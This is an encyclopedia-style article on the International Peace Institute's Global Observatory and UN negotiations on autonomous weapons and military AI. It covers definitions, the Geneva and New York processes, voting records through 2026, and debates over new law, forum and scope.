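# Commentary on military AI and autonomous weapons in the International Peace Institute's Global Observatory

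## The Global Observatory and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Global Observatory is an online publication on international affairs that the International Peace Institute (IPI), a think tank in New York, has run since 2011. It publishes short articles by experts and interviews with policymakers, and its main readers are the community around the United Nations. Its commentary on autonomous weapons and other military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) is part of a diplomatic debate. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under rules that let a single state block a decision. Since 2023 they have also discussed them at the UN General Assembly in New York, where states vote.

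### The publication and its publisher

The International Peace Institute (IPI) began in 1970 as a training academy for the UN. It now describes itself as an independent non-profit that works to strengthen multilateralism, meaning cooperation among many states through shared institutions. The IPI Global Observatory's *About Us* attributes the site's UN readership to the location of IPI's offices, which face UN headquarters. Albert Trithart, IPI's head of publications, runs the site.

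Contributors come from inside and outside IPI. When the site opened, the IPI Global Observatory's *About Us* (2011) named as contributors policymakers in governments and international organisations, and experts from think tanks, universities and the media. Today anyone can submit a pitch or a draft. The editors want 1,000 to 2,000 words, an opening that ties the subject to recent news, an angle on international cooperation, and little technical language. They refuse AI-generated text. The editorial team and other IPI staff review each submission and may ask for changes.

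Articles in the IPI Global Observatory give their authors' views, which the site states do not necessarily represent its own or IPI's. An article in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons is evidence of what its author thinks and of what the editors considered worth publishing, but it doesn't commit IPI to a position. The 2,000-word limit gives authors enough space to make an argument but seldom enough to document it. Technology is a fairly small part of what the site covers, with 37 articles under that heading, compared with 210 on peacekeeping and 132 on terrorism.

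### Autonomous weapons and military AI

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This wording is close to the definition that Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, used in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. The report noted that the US Department of Defense and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch had already accepted Heyns's definition, although they disagreed about much else.

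One example is the loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives into the target. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, traces these weapons to the 1980s and notes that either the drone's own sensors or an operator on the ground may locate the target. Only a drone that finds and attacks the target by itself fits the definition. Two drones that look identical can therefore be classified differently, depending on how their users set them up.

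Military AI is the wider category and covers any military use of artificial intelligence, including software that only helps people decide. UNODA's example is a computer-vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects in view but cannot act on them. The two categories only partly overlap. A landmine, which UNODA counts among the weapons with autonomous functions, works on its own once someone arms it, using a simple trigger and no AI. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore not apply to much of military AI, which is one reason the General Assembly handles military AI in separate resolutions.

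Much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as human intervention. Heyns used terms that are still common. A human is "in the loop" when a person makes the decision to fire, as with a remotely piloted drone, and "out of the loop" when the machine does. A human "on the loop" is in between, watching the machine and able to override it. Heyns doubted that this always gives the human real control, because a machine may decide in nanoseconds, on information the supervisor cannot see, which leaves the human out of the loop in practice. Many supporters of a treaty want the law to require more than a nominal power to override. They want "meaningful human control", a degree of real understanding and direction over the use of force.

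Diplomats have had to turn this into legal language. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft by the UN's group of experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), described such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon stays in the category even if a human set the parameters of the target beforehand, so a government cannot escape the rules by arguing that its programmers made the choice. A weapon that only damages objects or injures people also counts, despite the word "lethal". Read literally, the draft was narrower than Heyns's definition in one respect, because it covered only machines that perform all three tasks, and Heyns did not list identifying a target.

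### Two settings, two sets of rules

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains mostly general provisions. The prohibitions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over after a war. According to UNODA, any member state may propose a further protocol, which is how the CCW could produce binding law on autonomous weapons. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently is an encouraging precedent, because the parties adopted it before anyone had used such lasers in war.

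A protocol binds only the states that join it. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, of which 109 had joined the protocol on blinding lasers.

The obstacle is that the CCW decides by consensus, so any member state can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) blamed this practice for the lack of results in Geneva. The group has named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have used the rule to stop treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch is a party to this argument, as a co-founder of the treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, but its description of the rule is not in dispute. The case for consensus is that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks. A treaty would most need the consent of those states if it were to change what happens in war.

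The process is different in New York, where all 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly and have one vote each. According to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, and most other questions need a simple majority. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, and then to the full Assembly. Every member can vote at both stages, so each resolution on autonomous weapons has two sets of voting figures.

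No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly's resolutions on disarmament are only recommendations, which governments can legally ignore. The Assembly can convene meetings and widen the agenda. States outside the CCW can take part, and delegates can raise human rights, ethics and the risk of an arms race. These topics get less attention in Geneva, where the talks centre on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). The Assembly could also open treaty negotiations by a vote, though the treaty would again bind only the states that joined it.

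### From the Heyns report to September 2026

Heyns presented the report to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. UNODA credits Heyns with being the first to raise the alarm, though Heyns cited a 2010 report in which the previous holder of the post had already asked for an expert group on the subject. Heyns went further in 2013, asking states to adopt national moratoria on certain activities related to these weapons and the UN to set up a high-level panel. Governments able to build such weapons said at the time that they had no plans to use them. Heyns gave these statements little weight, noting that armies had at first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance.

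The CCW parties began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014. In 2017 they moved the talks into a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a forum of states rather than independent experts that is open to all CCW members. The group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019, which reaffirmed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons but committed states to no new rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres began calling for a ban in 2018, and in 2023 he asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. He proposed a two-tier approach that would prohibit weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate the rest.

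Two decisions in late 2023 shaped the next three years of talks. On 17 November the CCW parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let states draft the contents of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. On 22 December the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, which asked Guterres to collect the views of governments and others in a report. Austria introduced that resolution and those of the following two years.

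| Resolution | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | Against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 1 November 2023: 164–5–8 | 22 December 2023: 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 | 5 November 2024: 161–3–13 | 2 December 2024: 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 | 6 November 2025: 156–5–8 | 1 December 2025: 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

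The number of votes for the resolutions changed partly because attendance did, with 167 states taking part in the full Assembly's vote in 2023, 184 in 2024 and 177 in 2025. The changes among individual states are more informative. The United States neither opposed nor abstained in the first two Assembly votes, then voted against the third resolution. Israel went from abstaining to voting against. India voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second and did neither on the third. China abstained every time.

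Voting for these resolutions also did not mean voting for a treaty. In 2024 the Assembly only noted Guterres's calls for one. Human Rights Watch (2024) attributed this to a small number of states, above all the United States, that opposed any mandate to negotiate. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly agreed to two days of informal consultations in New York to complement the GGE's work, and urged the GGE to finish early, preferably by the end of 2025.

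Those consultations, which had no power to make decisions, took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries attended, at least two dozen of them from states outside the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The attendance supports the argument that the Geneva talks leave out interested governments. Many of the states present called for a treaty, and several raised the right to life and the question of who would be accountable for an unlawful killing by a machine.

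The third resolution, in late 2025, went slightly further on substance. The Assembly asked the CCW parties to work towards completing the GGE's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". States voted on that paragraph separately, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records 138 votes in favour in the full Assembly, 5 against and 14 abstentions. The paragraph received 26 fewer votes in favour than the resolution as a whole, although fewer states took part in the paragraph vote. The Assembly stepped back on procedure, encouraging "further exchanges" without scheduling any. Stop Killer Robots expressed disappointment at this in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

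The work therefore returned to Geneva, where the GGE met from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026, its last two sessions before the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference. The final session ran past midnight and produced a report by consensus. A week later, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the result was the product of 30 days of formal talks over three years, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The states had agreed on a characterization of the weapons, a requirement of human judgment and control, and measures to reduce risk and assign responsibility.

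To reach consensus, states accepted late changes that Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on, Human Rights Watch reported. They removed references to ethics, to the design and development of the weapons, and to their predictability and reliability. They also narrowed the text's scope from international law in general to humanitarian law alone. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome fell well below its expectations but was still a solid basis for negotiations. Türkiye, by contrast, had rejected the idea that the group's work should serve as a step towards a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript of the GGE's closing meeting.

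By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, and 70 of them were CCW parties. A year earlier, 42 states had said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. Human Rights Watch has given a much higher figure of more than 120 countries in favour of a treaty, but that seems to count support in principle rather than declared readiness to start negotiating. The 70 are about 55 per cent of the convention's 128 parties. A majority of that size would carry an ordinary vote in the General Assembly, but under the CCW's practice it is not enough for a decision, and the GGE recommended that the Review Conference decide by consensus what the group should do next. The conference met in November 2026 but could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal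 consensus*.

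## The articles, their authors and their arguments

At the end of March 2026, the IPI Global Observatory listed three articles under its AI tag. Judging by their titles and published summaries rather than the full texts, they deal with AI regulation in general and the use of AI in civilian government, and none is about military AI, autonomous weapons, the GGE or the General Assembly resolutions. The search did not cover the site's other subject tags or IPI's own website, so such articles may exist. The three articles do not show whether the site's contributors favour a treaty on autonomous weapons, voluntary rules or existing law.

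The AI tag is an incomplete index. Only one of the three articles also has the site's technology tag, which suggests that editors apply tags unevenly, and an article on weapons could easily be under another heading. The site's list of most popular topics doesn't include weapons or disarmament, and the smallest topic listed has 30 articles, so the site probably has no large collection under either name.

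The earliest of the three is Robert Muggah's *When It Comes to Responsible and Safe AI, a Global Divide Is Emerging*, from 11 April 2024. It covers the international push to regulate AI amid growing concern about the harm AI could do, and the title states the thesis.

Eduardo Albrecht's *Political Machines*, from 27 March 2025, comes closest to military AI. Albrecht uses the term "political machines" for AI systems that support or automate government decisions in areas such as policing, welfare, border control and resource allocation. Albrecht argues that these systems are becoming central to government while largely escaping public scrutiny, and that this changes the relationship between citizens and the state. As a result, Albrecht expects citizens' participation to become an urgent concern for international organisations.

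Read literally, Albrecht's definition would include software that helps an army choose targets. The premise about scrutiny probably applies at least as well to such software, since armed forces keep much of their targeting secret. The emphasis on citizens' participation is harder to apply, because the people an army targets are usually not citizens of the state it serves, so they would still have no say over the software.

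Eleonore Fournier-Tombs wrote the third article, *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, published on 15 September 2025. According to a United Nations University (UNU) notice of the same title, Fournier-Tombs was head of anticipatory action and innovation at the university's Centre for Policy Research. The UN had created the panel by a resolution in August 2025, on the recommendation of an advisory body that the secretary-general set up in 2023. The panel is to make an evidence-based assessment of AI's risks and opportunities every year. According to UNU's summary, the panel's success will depend on how it evaluates risk.

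Two of the articles appeared soon after sessions of the GGE, which met on 3–7 March and 1–5 September 2025, according to UNODA. Albrecht's was published 20 days after the first session ended and Fournier-Tombs's 10 days after the second. The timing is probably coincidental, since Fournier-Tombs was responding to the August resolution on the scientific panel and Albrecht's subject has no evident connection to the weapons talks.

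Over this period, new diplomatic consultations began in New York, and the debate widened from autonomous weapons to other military uses of AI. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm that studies arms and conflict, dates the widening to 2023. Three articles on other subjects are too little evidence to show whether the Global Observatory's commentary followed either change.

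## The disputed questions and the evidence on each

The three Global Observatory articles cover other subjects, so the arguments over autonomous weapons come from governments, campaign groups, the Red Cross and research institutes. They disagree about whether these weapons need new law, whether states should negotiate it under the CCW or elsewhere, and whether rules should also cover software that helps people choose targets.

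### Whether autonomous weapons need new law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose role includes promoting humanitarian law, wants a two-tier treaty that would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and weapons that target people. The ICRC explains its reasoning in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the group's last session.

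The argument against using autonomous weapons on people is that a person's legal status can change in a moment. A soldier who is badly wounded or tries to surrender is no longer a lawful target, and the weapon would have to detect the change. The ICRC finds it hard to think of a realistic combat situation in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Its proposed ban covers any system triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

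The ICRC would let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects are lawful targets only while an army is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that attacks the bus based on outdated information would kill civilians. The GGE's draft still included this limit on targets in December 2025 but no longer did by August 2026.

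Supporters of a treaty also want firm duties on human control and accountability, and the report that the GGE adopted in September 2026 includes some of what they want. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, lists the report's main measures. Armed forces should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation. They should be able to switch the weapons off where feasible, and should guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too much. Responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine. But the report presents these measures as a way of complying with existing law, and the ICRC later complained that the GGE had only confirmed general principles, without agreeing on specific prohibitions.

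The United States made the opposite case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises. It argued that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, if armed forces use them properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document, which states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and military practice change. This is consistent with the State Department's statement to Breaking Defense (2023) that it was not the right time to negotiate a treaty. The worry then was that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it.

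The United States has not ruled out written rules. In 2023 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons based on existing humanitarian law. In October 2026 the United States voted against the First Committee's resolution on autonomous weapons, but none of those five allies did. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that work with no human involvement, but that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones. The United Kingdom (2025) called the GGE's discussions constructive and detailed, which is compatible with support for either binding or non-binding rules.

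The ICRC's claim about people and the American claim about civilian safety are both plausible, and both depend on how well the weapons would perform in combat. A missile-defence system that fires at incoming rockets may well save civilians, but a drone that hunts individual soldiers in a town has a much harder task. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the ICRC's proposals would leave many autonomous weapons legal.

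States disagree about what existing law requires, and the evidence on this question is better. Before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye recorded a long list of reservations, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Türkiye understands the word "must" in the report to refer only to obligations that each state already has. It pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty containing many of the modern rules on attacks, and it did not accept that the report's wording reflects customary law binding on all states. It also denied that the references to human control create any new legal standard.

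This matters for weapons reviews, the legal checks a state carries out before using a new weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) notes that Article 36 of the same protocol requires many states to carry out these reviews. Any such duty for Türkiye would have to come from another source. The same sentence in a consensus report can therefore require different things of different armies, which counts against the view that existing law is enough. It is weaker evidence for a treaty, since Türkiye could decline to join that too.

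Field data would settle part of the dispute. The most useful data would be the weapons' error rates under realistic conditions, especially in recognising surrender and injury, compared with those of human soldiers in the same situations. On accountability, the strongest evidence would be an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon for which a court could hold nobody responsible because the commander had acted reasonably. Neither kind of evidence would answer people who object in principle to a machine deciding to kill someone, however accurate it is.

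### Geneva or another forum

Supporters of the CCW point to who takes part in it. The United States told the UN in 2024 that the GGE benefits from delegations with military, technical and legal experts, and that its conclusions reflect agreement among a diverse group of states. Japan took a similar view that year. It considered agreement essential for effective rules and wanted the states with advanced technology involved. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

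Even supporters of a treaty still backed the Geneva talks in August 2026. In a joint appeal, António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric called the November Review Conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

Critics of the CCW argue that the same states use their seats to block anything binding. The previous Review Conference, in 2021, had also failed to agree on steps towards new law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as Stop Killer Robots was then called, accused a minority including the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage. Seeking consensus can also weaken the texts that states do agree on. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium warned in 2026 against a "consensus spree", in which delegates delete paragraphs until nobody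 objects.

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, tested both arguments. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. By the middle of the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a protocol by 2028. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Ziegler gives a figure of nearly 100. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they would be about 77 per cent of its members, but the campaign's earlier counts included some non-parties.

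The proposals differed in what the GGE would write and how fast:

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of CCW parties | 25 days in 2027 |
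| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision that the conference adopted | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on disarmament and favours a treaty, followed the drafting closely. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way step by step. By Thursday evening the main parts of the 2028 proposal were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, a term that nobody seemed able to explain. It became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.

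At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By 3.30 a.m. the mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The account in 日本時事新聞, based on the final document that the UN disarmament office posted as adopted, gives substantially the same wording and adds that the document does not prejudge the instrument's nature.

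Reports differ on how responsible the United States was for this. The final document names no objectors. Ziegler, citing a Swissinfo report, says the United States was among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and the American working paper leaves little doubt about that. Løvold blames the United States and Russia for weakening the text during the week, but names only Russia as the obstacle in the last hours. The meeting was closed, so it isn't clear whether the United States would have accepted the 2 a.m. version if Russia had.

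The mandate is a modest advance on the previous one. The GGE had been collecting elements for an instrument and will now write it. The group must also consider whether humanitarian law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, though it also saw a strong signal in the number of states that wanted negotiations. Both descriptions are fair, but the ICRC's seems closer to the main point, because the GGE must adopt its recommendation by consensus. Any party that opposed a protocol in November 2026 can oppose it again in 2028.

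Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, the General Assembly's First Committee, which decides by majority, had voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW parties to move to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A vaguer text had won 156 votes a year earlier, so support grew as the request became firmer. But not all 163 states favour a treaty. The campaign counted 98 states for a binding instrument, and a government can vote for negotiations while hoping they produce something weaker.

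After the conference, Løvold concluded that states that want legal rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the convention and finished both quickly, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Both sides can cite this history, which shows that leaving the CCW can produce a treaty but that the strongest armies may ignore it.

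The choice of forum therefore depends on whether a treaty changes the behaviour of states that stay out, by making a weapon harder to buy, sell or defend in public. If it does, a treaty is worth having even without the main military powers. Otherwise, the case for waiting in Geneva is stronger, but only if those powers might eventually agree to something binding. The GGE's report in 2028 will be good evidence of whether they might. Another open-ended mandate would make it hard to argue that the CCW needs only more time.

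### Autonomous weapons alone or military AI as a whole

The Geneva mandate covers only weapons that choose their own targets. Many armed forces are more likely to use AI to suggest targets to a person, who then approves them. The GGE's agreed description of an autonomous weapon leaves out most of these uses because it excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing.

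The GGE's chair explained in September 2026 which weapons count as autonomous, according to the United Nations transcript. A weapon is autonomous if personnel give it a category of target, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which tanks to attack. If personnel pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it, they have chosen the targets themselves. The test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for.

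Suppose a program scans drone footage and phone records, ranks 200 people as likely fighters, and sends the list to an officer, who spends 20 seconds on each name and approves nearly all of them. Because a person has approved each target and the time of each attack, the strikes probably fall outside the description, even if the officer had no independent way to check the list. A drone that attacks one tank on its own would meet it. Rules for autonomous weapons alone could therefore focus more on the less dangerous case. They could also encourage armies to add a human approval step that changes very little.

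Humanitarian law still applies to the officer, who must take feasible precautions to verify a target. Privacy International's *statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues more broadly that human rights law already binds states throughout the life of an AI system, in peace and in war. But there are no specific rules for the officer's case, for example on how long a review must take or what information the reviewer must see.

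There are practical reasons to discuss military AI and autonomous weapons separately. Military AI includes logistics, maintenance and translation, and no single set of prohibitions would suit all of it. The CCW parties took twelve years to agree on a description of autonomous weapons, and a wider subject would give opponents more to dispute. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin argue in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, in SIPRI's yearbook, that a many-sided problem needs a many-sided response, which is consistent with separate talks. The campaigners, however, have not treated the subjects as wholly separate. When the Review Conference ended, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, included AI in the targeting cycle among the technologies already on the battlefield.

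The UN has taken the separate route. Resolution 80/58, which UNODA dates to 1 December 2025, arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. It objected that this one could lead towards global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

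That was a larger change than the vote alone suggests. In 2023, one American argument against a weapons treaty was that it would ignore the dangers of faulty algorithms in other military uses, and the United States offered voluntary principles for all military AI instead. Two years later, it opposed a meeting that could not adopt any rules. The earlier argument for a wider scope is still reasonable, but the United States no longer makes it at the UN.

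Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first such gathering under UN auspices. India, which had voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons, told the meeting that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. India also asked for human oversight throughout the life of a system and for fair access to the technology for developing countries. The request for fair access helps explain why some governments are wary of restrictions, which they fear would preserve the lead of countries that already have the technology.

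The meeting's formal product was a non-binding factual summary for the First Committee that autumn. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes a chance to combine the scattered initiatives on military AI in one permanent forum, but predicts difficulty because the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

Voting elsewhere supports that caution. Only 35 of the 80 states at a 2026 conference on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a list of recommendations, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, with France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voting against. The comparison is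 rough because the bodies and texts differed, but 167 states were willing to talk about military AI and far fewer would endorse particular limits on it. The low number of signatures in A Coruña also weakens the claim that non-binding rules are easy to agree on.

Records of real targeting decisions would do most to show whether the gap matters. An investigator would want to know how long officers spent on each recommendation, how often they rejected one, what other information they could see, and how often the software was wrong. If officers regularly catch its mistakes, human approval is a real safeguard and rules for autonomous weapons may be enough. If they approve nearly everything, the distinction between the two kinds of system does little to protect civilians. Armies hold these records but rarely publish them, so it might be useful to agree early on a rule that armies must keep them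 and show them to investigators.
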